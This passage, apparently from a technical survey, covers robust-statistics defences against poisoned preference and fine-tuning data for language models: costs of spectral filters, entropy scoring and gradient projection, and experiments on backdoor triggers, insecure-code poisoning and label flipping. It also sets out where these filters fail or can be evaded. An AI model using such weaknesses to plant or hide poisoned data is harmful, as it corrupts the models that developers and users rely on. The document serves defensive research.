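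Subtler attacks take longer to rule out. To tell an eigenvalue of 1.45 from the corrected threshold of 1.52, the developer must estimate it to within about 2%, which takes roughly 240 steps of power iteration. This method always underestimates the top eigenvalue, so stopping too early could let a corrupted dataset pass.

| Step, for d = 4,096 and n = 100,000 | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|
| Power iteration, 4 steps | 3 billion |
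| Power iteration, 240 steps | 0.2 trillion |
| Logistic fit, 100 gradient steps | 0.08 trillion |
| Covariance | 1.7 trillion |
| All eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the covariance | about 0.3 trillion |
| Whitening every difference vector | 1.7 trillion |
| Covariance of 1,000,000 trusted pairs | 17 trillion |
| Embedding the 100,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model | 800,000 trillion |

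The full eigendecomposition takes a small multiple of d³ (69 billion) operations. A developer can often skip it, because any matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ whitens the data. Two such matrices differ only by a rotation, which changes neither the eigenvalues nor the filter's scores. A Cholesky factorisation, which splits Σ into a triangular matrix and its transpose, gives such a W in about 11 billion multiply-adds.

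The last row assumes 1,000 tokens per comparison (two responses with their prompts) and one multiply-add per parameter per token. Embedding a single comparison then takes 8 trillion multiply-adds, almost five times as many as computing the covariance of the whole dataset. Embedding the million trusted pairs recommended earlier for whitening would take ten times as much computation as embedding the comparisons. It would be by far the largest computation in the procedure, unless the frozen model also writes the responses and the developer saves its hidden states during generation.

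Gradient filtering needs almost no extra memory, because each gradient of a linear reward is xᵢ times a single number. Power iteration on the gradients therefore uses the stored difference vectors plus 100,000 numbers. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran two to four rounds of fitting and filtering in their experiments with Sever. Trimmed maximum likelihood needs no eigenvectors. Its theorem allows roughly 7,000 rounds, and running all of them with 100 gradient steps each would take about 570 trillion multiply-adds, or a minute on the same GPU.

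### Measured running times

Robust methods used to be slower. In 1997 the statistician Peter Huber complained that the estimators his field had recently proposed could not handle even a 2,000-by-50 matrix. Twenty years later, Diakonikolas and colleagues ran their mean filter on a laptop with 400,000 points in 400 dimensions. The running example has about 2.5 times as many numbers as their dataset.

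Anderson and Phillips timed several methods on a 2022 MacBook Air, using Gaussian data with planted outliers. All the methods in the table reached similar accuracy, so they differ mostly in speed. The last column gives the time for n = d = 500 multiplied by 13,400, the ratio of nd² in the running example to nd² in their test.

| Method | n = 200, d = 500 | n = 500, d = 500 | Scaled to the running example |
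|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 0.08 s | 0.20 s | 45 minutes |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 0.35 s | 0.71 s | 2.6 hours |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala's method | 0.64 s | 0.81 s | 3 hours |
| Projected gradient descent | 73 s | 82 s | 13 days |
| Semidefinite program, corrected threshold | 266 s | 1,183 s | 6 months |

The scaling is crude. It probably overstates the time for the filter, because computations on small matrices use a processor inefficiently and a careful implementation would use power iteration. It probably greatly understates the time for the semidefinite program.

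The spectral filter is fast because each round needs one covariance matrix and one eigenvector, and a few rounds usually suffice. Entropy scoring also needs the matrix exponential, which the code approximates with a polynomial in the covariance and a few random projections to avoid a full eigendecomposition. A bad threshold increases running time and reduces accuracy. With the uncorrected threshold, entropy scoring took 2.7 seconds at n = d = 500 because it kept deleting genuine points.

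Projected gradient descent gives every point a weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance. Anderson and Phillips ran it for 15 steps, each of which computes one top eigenvector and projects the weights back onto the allowed set. Computing 15 top eigenvectors of 500-by-500 matrices should take about a second, so most of the 82-second runtime probably comes from the implementation.

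The semidefinite program also chooses weights, but it caps the top eigenvalue with a constraint and is solved with a general-purpose solver. At every step, such solvers typically build and solve a dense system of equations with one unknown per data point. For 100,000 comparisons, the matrix of that system would have 10 billion entries, or 80 GB in double precision. The method also solves several such programs in a row. It runs in polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial is too high for the method to be practical at this size.

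### Data that do not fit in memory

The 26 million pairs that Liu and colleagues trained on would take 430 GB to store at d = 4,096. The covariance is a sum over comparisons, so a program can read the data from disk in batches and keep only the running total in memory, which takes 67 MB. Keeping track of which comparisons earlier rounds deleted is harder.

*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proposes storing the deletion rules instead of the list of survivors. Each rule is a direction and a cut-off, which together take about d numbers to store. On each pass, the program applies all the earlier rules to each comparison as it arrives and adds the comparison to the new covariance if it survives. The number of rounds matters because each round reads the whole dataset, and a pass over 430 GB takes about 85 seconds at 5 GB per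 second. The spectral filter's worst case of about d rounds would take four days, while entropy scoring, which needs on the order of (log d)² rounds, would take under two hours.

A streaming method reads each data point only once and uses memory nearly proportional to d. Since it can't return to earlier points, each round draws fresh ones and uses the stored rules to sample from a cleaner distribution. A version for logistic regression reaches an error of order √ε on whitened Gaussian features, but it needs about d²/ε comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, that is 1.7 billion comparisons, compared with about 400,000 (d/ε) for methods that store the data. The theorem also assumes that the attacker fixes a corrupted distribution before sampling begins, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reads the dataset and then picks which comparisons to replace.

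For an embedding-based reward, this isn't worthwhile, because it saves only the 67 MB covariance matrix and requires thousands of times as much data. It makes more sense at the 65,536 features of a large sparse autoencoder, where the covariance takes 17 GB, or when the developer can't store the data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives a one-pass method for estimating the mean of Gaussian data when the attacker can only add points. It runs in time of about nd + 1/ε², with the second term slightly larger than that. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) does the same for the leading principal component, which is useful to a developer who projects the features and worries that planted points influenced the directions.

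### Robust covariance without the huge matrix

Robustly estimating the covariance looks much harder, because it means filtering the matrices xxᵀ, whose own covariance has d² rows and columns. At d = 4,096, storing that covariance would take about 1.1 petabytes. Fourth moments like these limited the 2017 covariance experiments of Diakonikolas and colleagues to d = 100.

A program can run power iteration without forming this matrix. A direction in the space of d-by-d matrices is a matrix M, and the component of xxᵀ along it is xᵀMx. Each step therefore computes xᵢᵀMxᵢ for every comparison, subtracts the average, and uses the results as weights in a new sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ. The step takes about as much computation as two ordinary covariance matrices and stores only d² numbers.

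*Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019) uses the same structure inside a fast solver for semidefinite programs. Given about d²/ε² Gaussian samples, its method runs in time d^3.26 for fixed ε, compared with at least d⁵ for the original filter. The running time also includes a factor of 1/ε⁸, which is 10¹⁶ at ε = 1%. *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time* (Li and Ye, 2020) removes that factor by replacing the solver with entropy scoring. Up to logarithmic factors, its method takes no longer than computing the ordinary covariance of the same data.

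At d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, that comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds, or three days on the GPU assumed above. Embedding the 170 billion pairs the method needs would take nearly half a million times as long. The data therefore limits robust covariance estimation, since the arithmetic is feasible.

A rough covariance estimate needs far less data when very few comparisons are false. The method in Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2025), *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator*, compares points in pairs. It needs only slightly more than d samples to estimate the variance to within 50% in every direction, provided ε is well below 1/√d. Planted points that dominate the variance along some direction after whitening must lie about 1/√ε out along it, so two of them have an inner product of about 1/ε. The inner product of two genuine points is random, with a typical size of √d = 64. At ε = 0.1%,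 the inner product of a planted pair is about 1,000, which stands out clearly, but at 1% it is only about 100. Duchi and colleagues warn that the method fails catastrophically once ε reaches the order of 1/√d, which is 1.6% here.

The algorithm splits the data in half, whitens each half with the covariance of the other, and runs a spectral filter only on points that have a large inner product with some other point. In the running example, the inner products take about 10 trillion multiply-adds per round, and at ε = 0.1% the expected number of rounds is at most 200. The whole computation would take a few minutes on a GPU.

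### Gradients of a whole model

Everything so far assumes that the features stay fixed. If the developer trains every layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, each comparison has a gradient with 8 billion entries, and storing these gradients becomes a problem. Researchers who study influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affects a model, face the same problem and developed most of the workarounds.

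| Stored for each comparison | Numbers | For 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector of a linear reward | 4,096 | 1.6 GB |
| Full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 3.2 PB |
| Gradient of low-rank adapters | 42 million | 15.6 TB |
| Adapter gradient, compressed | 65,000 | 24.4 GB |
| Full gradient, randomly projected | 2,280 | 0.9 GB |

**Using only some of the parameters.** Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices that developers add to a frozen model. The adapter rows in the table come from *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), which studies a reward model trained this way. When developers train only the adapters, the adapter gradients are the complete gradients. But the guarantee for Sever needs more than p/ε comparisons for p parameters, which is billions for 42 million parameters at ε = 1%.

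Filtering on the last layer's gradient takes less computation still. For a reward model with a linear output layer, this is the gradient of a linear reward on the current features, so the filter can miss comparisons that damage the layers below. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the output layer of a language model and keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns of its gradient. It measures how evenly each example's gradient spreads over its singular directions and removes the examples with the most even spread. This takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, or one to three hours for the 200,000 responses in the running example. Like the simple rules that Sever outperformed, the method scores examples one at a time, and it has no guarantee like the spectral filter's.

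**Random projection.** Multiplying each gradient by a random matrix with k rows approximately preserves lengths and inner products, even when k is far smaller than the number of parameters, p. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) project each gradient to k = 100 log p dimensions, run a spectral filter there, and average the full gradients whose projections pass the filter. For 8 billion parameters, k is about 2,280. In their experiments on models with up to 130 million parameters, a training step took about 2 seconds with this method and 30 to 40 seconds with filters that work on blocks of 1,000 coordinates.

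The projection itself takes about 18 trillion multiply-adds per comparison at this size, close to the computation needed for the gradient, and a dense random matrix would fill 73 TB. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that even fast projection methods can take more computation than the gradients they compress. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses a common remedy, projecting each weight matrix's gradient separately by multiplying it on both sides by small random matrices.

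Projection also weakens the filter because it compresses the variance of d directions into k, which raises the background variance that a planted direction must exceed. By random matrix theory, a direction in whitened data stands out only if its variance exceeds about 1 + √(d/k), ignoring sampling error. With d = 4,096 and k = 832, that threshold is 3.2 instead of the usual 1.52, so planted points making up 1% of the data could shift the mean by about 0.15 instead of 0.07. With 8 billion equally variable directions, the threshold would be about 1,900. Real gradients vary far more in some directions than others, so projection should weaken the filter less than this, but the developer would have to measure by how much.

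Lee and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the dimension d, but it is √20 · (2/ε + 2) times the largest standard deviation of the genuine data, or about 900 standard deviations at ε = 1%. The bound gets looser as the corruption ε shrinks, so the evidence for small ε is mostly experimental.

Compression can also learn its directions from the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) does this and then keeps only one bit per coordinate. On models of up to 32 billion parameters, the method stays competitive with others that use over 100 times as much storage. It is designed to preserve influence estimates, but the spectral filter scores how far out a point lies, which one bit per coordinate discards. An attacker's comparisons would also help to choose the directions.

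A developer can also cut the gradient into blocks of, say, 1,000 coordinates and filter each block separately, which keeps every covariance matrix small. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) showed in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that this brings back an error that grows with the square root of the dimension, because small errors in many blocks add up. They also argue that the difficulty is fundamental, since any fast method for strong robust averaging would give a fast way to find the direction of largest variance. Lee and colleagues responded by finding that direction approximately, through random projection. A linear reward on 4,096 features doesn't need splitting.

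A developer can run power iteration without storing any gradients. Each step needs the component of each comparison's gradient along v and a weighted sum of the gradients. The component is the rate at which the comparison's loss changes as the weights move along v, which automatic differentiation computes during a forward pass. The weighted sum is the gradient of a weighted sum of the losses, which an ordinary training step computes. One step of power iteration therefore takes about as much compute as two passes of training over the data, and it uses the exact gradients. Ten steps would be enough for a crude attack, but a subtle one would need a couple of hundred, which is too many for most developers. The gradients also change as the lower layers train, so the developer would have to repeat the search at later stages of training.

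## Tests on embeddings and on preference data

A full test of the methods described so far would add false comparisons to real preference data, whiten and filter the difference vectors, fit a linear reward to the rest, and measure how far the reward had moved. Mandal and colleagues combine these steps in one algorithm and prove bounds for it. Several experiments test parts of the procedure on real data, mostly with models much smaller than those developers use today.

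### Robust averages of artificial data

Anderson and Phillips first compared robust averages on artificial data, where they knew the true mean. They drew the genuine points from a Gaussian in d = 500 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction. In their basic attack, 10% of the points are planted in a tight cluster at distance √500 ≈ 22 from the true mean, as far out as a typical genuine point. They gave each method the true share of planted points. The table shows the distance between each estimate and the true mean, averaged over five runs.

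| Method | n = 500 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Spectral filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala's method | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| Semidefinite program, usual threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 |
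| Semidefinite program, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 |

Averaging only the genuine points would give an error of about √(500/450) = 1.05 for n = 500 and 1.67 for n = 200. With the corrected threshold, the spectral filter and entropy scoring both have errors within 0.03 of these values.

With the usual threshold, both do far worse than the plain average. That threshold is 1.69 for 10% corruption, but when n = d the top eigenvalue of clean data is about 4, so both keep deleting points until hardly any remain. A single point lies about 22 from the true mean, so an error of 20.81 is roughly what one remaining point would give, and 13.49 is roughly what three would give. The top eigenvalue of clean data falls below the usual threshold only above about 11 points per dimension when ε = 10%, and about 220 when ε = 1%. For d = 4,096, 220 points per dimension is more than 900,000 comparisons.

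The corrected methods also did well against two planted clusters and against a mixture of distant and subtle outliers. Anderson and Phillips then tried an attack that only deletes genuine points, removing the most extreme 10% along one direction. No method beat the plain average. Such a deletion moves a Gaussian mean by about 0.2 standard deviations and leaves no excess variance for a filter to detect.

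A simpler method did well against planted clusters. It splits the data into ten groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the ten averages in each coordinate. This is surprising in theory, because if the groups are random, about 10% of the points in each are planted, so every group average moves by about 2.2 and the median moves with them. The method would work if the planted points sat next to each other in the data and landed in the same group. A developer whose data are in random order shouldn't count on this result.

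Real embeddings are not Gaussian, so Anderson and Phillips also varied the distribution of the genuine data. Results changed little with Laplace or Poisson coordinates. With much heavier tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the robust methods beat even the average of the genuine points, which is a poor estimator for such data. Results were worse when the genuine data formed three clusters. The spectral filter's error grew as corruption increased, and Anderson and Phillips suggest that it may have deleted a whole genuine cluster. Preference data that mix computer code, mathematics and casual conversation could well form such clusters.

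### A word with two meanings

In a test on language-model embeddings, Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT write 400 sentences that use "field" to mean farmland and 400 that use it to mean an area of study. They ran the sentences through MiniLM (d = 384), T5 (d = 512), BERT and ALBERT (both d = 768), and took the last-layer vector at the word "field". The farmland vectors were the genuine data. Each test used 400 vectors, of which 0% to 45% were study vectors, and measured the distance from each estimate to the average of all 400 farmland vectors.

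They did not whiten the vectors but rescaled them by the trace, as described earlier, so that the variance averaged 1 across directions.

The spectral filter failed on all four models, even with the corrected threshold. It did worse than the plain average even when every vector was for the farmland meaning. Entropy scoring nearly matched the average of the genuine vectors on all four models and at every level of contamination, but only with an extra rule that Anderson and Phillips call early halting. This rule stops the deletions once they have removed more than twice the assumed share of false points. Without it, entropy scoring also did much worse than the plain average. Swapping the roles of the two meanings gave nearly the same results.

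The rescaling explains most of the filter's failure. After rescaling, the 768 eigenvalues for BERT sum to 768. The corrected threshold for n = 400 and d = 768 is about 8.3, so the filter starts deleting points once one direction holds more than 1.1% of the variance. For MiniLM the limit is 1.6%. Genuine embeddings easily exceed these limits. In the small model that Wang measured, the top direction of the last layer held about 13% of the variance. With that share and 768 features, the standard deviation along the top direction is about 10 after rescaling, instead of the 1 that the filter's Gaussian tail test is designed for. The test therefore deletes ordinary genuine vectors as outliers.

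The limit is even tighter in the running example (d = 4,096, n = 100,000, ε = 1%), where the threshold of 1.52 allows a single direction only 0.04% of the variance, so rescaling by the trace cannot replace whitening at that size. A threshold in the wrong units can also be too loose and miss every outlier, as Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues often saw on unwhitened activations.

Early halting helps entropy scoring because it overrides the threshold. Each pass deletes half the assumed share, so with an assumed share of 10%, the rule stops the process after about five passes, when a little over a fifth of the data has been deleted. On these embeddings, the method in effect deleted a fixed number of the highest-scoring vectors. This worked well, but the certificate that makes the spectral filter trustworthy does not apply, because the variance of the remaining data is still above the threshold.

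The same halting rule hardly helped the spectral filter. Anderson and Phillips also replaced the filter's tail test with a rule that deletes a fixed share of points per pass, leaving the scoring of points as its only difference from entropy scoring. This repaired most of the damage on clean embeddings but not on contaminated ones, so the scoring seems to matter. The spectral filter scores vectors only along the top eigenvector. If that direction reflects something common to both meanings, such as the word's position in the sentence, the filter deletes farmland and study vectors alike. Entropy scoring adds up scores along many directions and can still detect the difference in meaning.

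This explanation may be incomplete. Anderson and Phillips report that results changed little in simple experiments as α varied from 0.5 to 200, and at 200 entropy scoring depends almost entirely on the top few directions.

### Images, single words and the assumed share

Anderson and Phillips ran similar tests on images of cats with images of dogs mixed in. They used four image models with 512 to 2,048 features and 1,000 images. Entropy scoring with early halting again came close to the average of the cat images, even with twice as many features as images, and the spectral filter failed again. Even with 5,000 images and 512 features, only entropy scoring and the median of group averages consistently beat the plain average.

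Their smallest dataset consisted of 100 vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Unpleasant words contaminated a set of pleasant ones. Entropy scoring was the best method at 200 and 300 features, but its estimate never got close to the average of the pleasant words. Other methods beat it at 50 and 100 features.

In all these tests, the methods were given the true share of false points, which a developer would have to guess. To study the effect of wrong guesses, Anderson and Phillips fixed the true share at 20% in artificial data and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%.

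| Method | Assumed share too low | Assumed share too high |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral filter, corrected threshold | Little change | Little change |
| Entropy scoring, no early halting | Little change | Little change |
| Entropy scoring with early halting | Worse | Little change |
| Projected gradient descent | Worse | Little change |
| Trimming a fixed share in each coordinate | Little change | Worse in some settings |

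The spectral filter barely uses the assumed share of planted points, because its corrected threshold depends only on n and d. Entropy scoring uses that share to decide how much to delete in each pass. If the guess is too low, it deletes less per pass but makes more passes, and the threshold still stops it at about the right place. Early halting removes this protection. If the true share is 20% and the developer assumes 5%, the early-halting rule stops deletion soon after 10% of the data has been removed, leaving at least a third of the planted points.

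Overestimates were harmless in this experiment because the data were Gaussian and the threshold stopped the deletions before the halting rule applied. The threshold did not stop the deletions on the "field" vectors, so an overestimate there would probably lead to the deletion of more genuine data, up to twice the assumed share. Anderson and Phillips did not test this, since they varied the assumed share only on artificial data.

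The "field" results are encouraging, but the test setting differs from a reward model in several ways. The four models date from 2018 to 2020 and have at most 768 features. Each vector represents one word, whereas a reward model needs a vector for a whole response. The contamination consists of ordinary sentences, but an attacker who knew the method could choose vectors that score lower. The test measures an average, so for preferences it corresponds to the signed mean and provides little evidence about a logistic fit. Planted comparisons on a single topic might form a cluster as the study vectors do, but flipped labels would not.

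### A linear reward under a live attack

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear reward to real human feedback. It uses HelpSteer, an open dataset in which people rate responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Responses are rated individually rather than compared in pairs, so the model learns from one response at a time.

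They ran each prompt and response through BERT and kept the 30 directions with the largest variance. They centred the features, added a constant, and scaled every vector to length at most 1. They then mapped the ratings onto the range from −1 to 1 and multiplied each feature vector by its rating to get a vector z, which plays the same role as the signed vector o·x in a comparison. A middle rating of 2 maps to 0, so z is zero and the example gives the model no information.

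The model minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − θ·z) plus a penalty (σ/2)‖θ‖². It sees one example at a time and updates θ with learning rate η:

θ ← (1 − ση)θ + ηz if θ·z ≤ 1, and θ ← (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

At each step, the attacker supplies the example with probability ε, and can choose any vector of length at most 1 after seeing the current θ. Unlike the attackers considered so far, this one can respond to training as it happens but cannot choose which genuine examples to overwrite.

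The update rule shows why the penalty limits the effect of false data. In the long run, the average θ is 1/σ times the average of z over all steps, with z counted as zero at steps where θ·z > 1. False vectors make up a share ε of the stream and have length at most 1, so they contribute at most ε/σ to the average θ. For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.17 with σ = 0.06 and 3.3 with σ = 0.003. Like the bound for logistic regression, it is a gradient error divided by a curvature, but here the curvature comes from the penalty. A stronger penalty also shrinks the contribution of the genuine data.

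Bose and colleagues compute a sharper bound, which they call a certificate. It limits the average loss that any attacker of this kind can cause in the long run. Take any function λ(θ), and let θ′ be the weights after one more update. The long-run loss is then at most the largest value, over all θ and all false vectors, of

E[λ(θ′)] + loss(θ) − λ(θ).

Once training has settled into a steady state, θ′ has the same distribution as θ, so the two λ terms cancel on average. The average of the whole expression is then the average loss, which cannot exceed the expression's maximum, so every choice of λ gives a valid bound. Bose and colleagues restrict λ to quadratic functions, which lets them search for a low bound by convex optimisation.

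Their defence keeps all the data. It tries 25 combinations of learning rate and penalty and picks the one with the best trade-off between ordinary loss and the certificate. They simulated three kinds of attacker to see how close real attacks come to the certificate. Two used gradients to find the most damaging vector, in one step or in several, and the third flipped labels. On image classification with 1% to 5% false data, the loss under the best attack always stayed below the certificate.

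The paper presents its HelpSteer results as curves, without giving numbers in the text. Some combinations of learning rate and penalty had high certificates and also did badly under the simulated attacks, while others had much lower certificates. This shows that the training settings affect how much harm false ratings can do, but the curves compare settings of one method and do not test a filter.

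The method would be hard to scale up because the certificate's program has a d-by-d matrix of unknowns and four more unknowns for every feature of every example. This is manageable with 30 features, but with d = 4,096 and n = 100,000 there are about 1.6 billion unknowns. Keeping only 30 directions also risks deleting part of the reward, as the earlier results on truthfulness suggest.

### Searching fine-tuning data for poison

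A separate line of work uses spectral methods to find poisoned examples in the data that train a whole network. Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry began it in 2018 with spectral signatures, a method for detecting backdoor attacks on image classifiers. In these attacks, a trigger such as a small mark on an image makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The method trains the network on the poisoned data and records its internal vector for each example. It centres the vectors, finds the direction of largest variance, and removes the examples furthest from the centre along it. This is one round of the spectral filter with a fixed removal quota. In 2021, Jonathan Hayase, Weihao Kong, Raghav Somani and Sewoong Oh used robust statistics to improve detection in a defence called SPECTRE.

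Language models that write code are a harder case because programs can be written in many ways, which can spread the poison's signal over more than one direction. For this reason, Goutham Ramakrishnan and Aws Albarghouthi argued in 2022 for using the top several directions for code.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested spectral signatures against poison with no trigger. The training data were about 1,200 descriptions of programming tasks, each paired with Python code. In the poisoned examples, a working but insecure program replaces the secure one, and the description stays the same. Improta fine-tuned three models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5) on data with 0% to 20% poison and applied spectral signatures to the output of each model's encoder, the part that reads the input.

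On clean data, the method wrongly flagged 10% of the examples. The bottom row of the table gives the expected results of flagging 10% of the examples at random. "Correct flags" is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and "found" is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Model | 5% poison: correct flags | 5% poison: found | 20% poison: correct flags | 20% poison: found |
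|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 5% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| CodeT5+ | 14% | 28% | 50% | 25% |
| AST-T5 | 7% | 8% | 25% | 12% |
| Random flags on 10% of the data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

CodeT5+ did two to three times as well as chance, AST-T5 did about as well as chance, and CodeBERT did far worse than chance at 20% poison. For CodeT5+ at 5% poison, the method would catch about 17 of the 60 poisoned examples and delete about 100 genuine ones.

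The choice of features probably explains much of this. The encoder's input is the description, which the attacker left unchanged, while the poison is in the program. A filter on the encoder's output can therefore detect which tasks the attacker chose, but not the changes to their programs. Filtering difference vectors has the same limitation when only the labels are false.

Improta also ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code directly for known security flaws. At a 5% poisoning rate, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 genuine ones. It beat every method based on the models' internal vectors. Another of those methods, which clusters the vectors into two groups, was so unstable that in one configuration it misclassified 61% of a clean dataset.

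### Detection from gradients

Gradients depend on the answer as well as the input, so they can reveal changes that don't appear in the encoder's output. GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues, did much better in their tests. It scores each example by how evenly its output-layer gradient spreads over singular directions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned, using four kinds of trigger. The attacks succeeded on 50% to 99.5% of triggered questions without a defence, and on none after GradSentry filtered the data.

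GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned examples found with the share of deletions that were correct. Together, these results give the share of genuine examples that GradSentry deleted.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples found | Genuine examples deleted |
|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 8–10% |
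| NQ | 100% | about 0.6% |
| CoQA | 100% | under 0.1% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | under 0.1% |

A rival method, GraCeFul, clusters the gradients. On WebQA it deleted no genuine examples but missed about 11% of the poisoned ones. GradSentry's false deletions matter more when poison is rare. At poison rates of 5% or less, GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but about three in ten of the examples it deleted were genuine.

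Zhao and colleagues argue that the scores are high because a poisoned example must teach the model two things at once, the normal task and the link between trigger and response. Answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of the effect. The output layer's gradient for one answer is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so an answer with six tokens has at most six non-zero singular values. Its score is at most log 6 / log 16 = 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7 that GradSentry falls back on when the scores do not separate clearly. All four attacks add the same sentence to the answer, inviting the user to click a link. Answers to factual questions are often only a few words long, so the added sentence raises the maximum possible score regardless of its content. If length does explain part of the effect, the method could lose much of its power on preference data, where responses are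 hundreds of tokens long.

The threshold is also fragile. Zhao and colleagues computed the gradients for other layers as well. For the best layer in the middle of the network, the ideal threshold would have given an F1 score of 95%. The automatic threshold gave 18%, the same score as deleting the whole dataset when 10% of it is poisoned.

GradSentry can't be applied directly to a linear reward on frozen features, because each comparison's gradient is then its difference vector times a single number. Treated as a matrix, a vector has only one non-zero singular value, so every comparison would get the same score of zero. A method can detect the difference between genuine and planted comparisons only by comparing their gradients with one another, as Sever does.

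## Choosing the corruption level and checking the result

A developer has to choose ε without knowing the true share of false data, and then decide whether to trust the fitted reward.

### Setting ε from the sources

A developer can choose ε by listing who could supply false comparisons and working out what share of the data each controls. Bose and colleagues interpret ε similarly, as the fraction of people giving feedback who are hostile. Annotators rarely label equal amounts, so the average share is misleading. If 50 annotators label 100,000 comparisons, the average is 2%, but the two busiest might account for 11% between them. To protect against any two dishonest annotators, the developer must then set ε to 11% or limit how much one person may label.

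The same reasoning applies to vendors and public datasets. If a public dataset supplies 30% of the training pairs and outsiders may have planted 5% of it, the dataset adds 1.5% to ε. If the publisher is untrustworthy, the dataset adds the full 30%, which is too much for any of these methods.

When comparisons arrive continuously, the relevant corruption level is the corrupted share of the data in each refit. An attacker who supplies 1% of a year's comparisons but sends them all in one week controls about a third of that week's data.

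Mistakes that many annotators share count toward ε, such as a preference for longer answers caused by a badly written instruction, but ordinary mistakes mostly don't. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. But random label errors mainly shorten θ, and with Gaussian features they leave its direction unchanged. Setting ε = 30% to cover them would do far more harm than the errors, because trimming would delete nearly every genuine upset.

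### What a wrong guess costs

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes the risks of guessing the share of corrupted data. If the guess is below the true share, the error guarantee no longer applies and the error can be arbitrarily large. If the guess is above the true share, the guaranteed error grows with the guess. For the mean of whitened Gaussian data, the guaranteed error, ignoring constants, is 0.02 for a guess of 1%, 0.09 for 5% and 0.15 for 10%.

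The spectral filter's corrected threshold R does not depend on ε, so a wrong guess for ε changes the guarantee more than it changes which points the filter deletes. In the running example (d = 4,096, n = 100,000, R = 1.52), planted points can hide a shift in the mean of 0.07 if ε is 1%, but 0.16 if it is 5%. A developer who guesses 1% when the true value is 5% gets the same reward but underestimates its possible error by more than half.

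Trimming by loss depends on ε, and guessing too high makes the reward overconfident, so it is reasonable to use a cautious, high ε to compute the guarantee and a lower one for trimming.

### Methods that need no ε

Jain and colleagues also give a way to avoid guessing the corruption level. It works with any robust estimator whose error is at most a known function f(β) whenever β, the assumed share of corrupted data, is at least the true share.

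1. Run the estimator for a series of shares, such as 16%, 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%.
2. Call two estimates compatible if the distance between them is at most the sum of their error bounds.
3. Choose the smallest share whose estimate is compatible with the estimates for all larger shares.

Suppose the true share α is in the series. Every estimate with β ≥ α lies within f(β) of the truth, so these estimates are all compatible. The rule therefore chooses α or a smaller value. The chosen estimate is within 2f(α) of the estimate for α, which is within f(α) of the truth, so its error is at most 3f(α). If α falls between two values in the series, the next value up replaces α in this argument. Jain and colleagues also prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee a factor below 2.

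The rule is coarse because f has to include the constants and the sampling error. In the running example, sampling error alone makes f at least 0.20 for the mean, so the rule accepts any two estimates within 0.40 of each other. It would detect a planted cluster that moves the mean by 0.64 but miss a shift of 0.3. Jain and colleagues leave regression and gradient descent as open extensions. The argument should apply to θ wherever a theorem bounds the error in θ, but that bound also depends on the curvature.

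A less formal check is probably more useful. The developer refits the reward with several trimming shares and caps on the number of deletions, then compares the logits on a fixed set of trusted comparisons. The refits use nearly the same data, so most of the sampling error cancels and a sudden change is easier to see. If the logits jump when the cap rises from 2% to 4%, a small group of comparisons has a large influence on the reward, and the developer should inspect that group.

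Other methods replace ε with something easier to choose. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (2020) uses an error tolerance, and the number of points it needs depends on that tolerance, not on the true corruption. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-text pairs, adapts how much it removes to the data. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations but still removes genuine examples from clean data.

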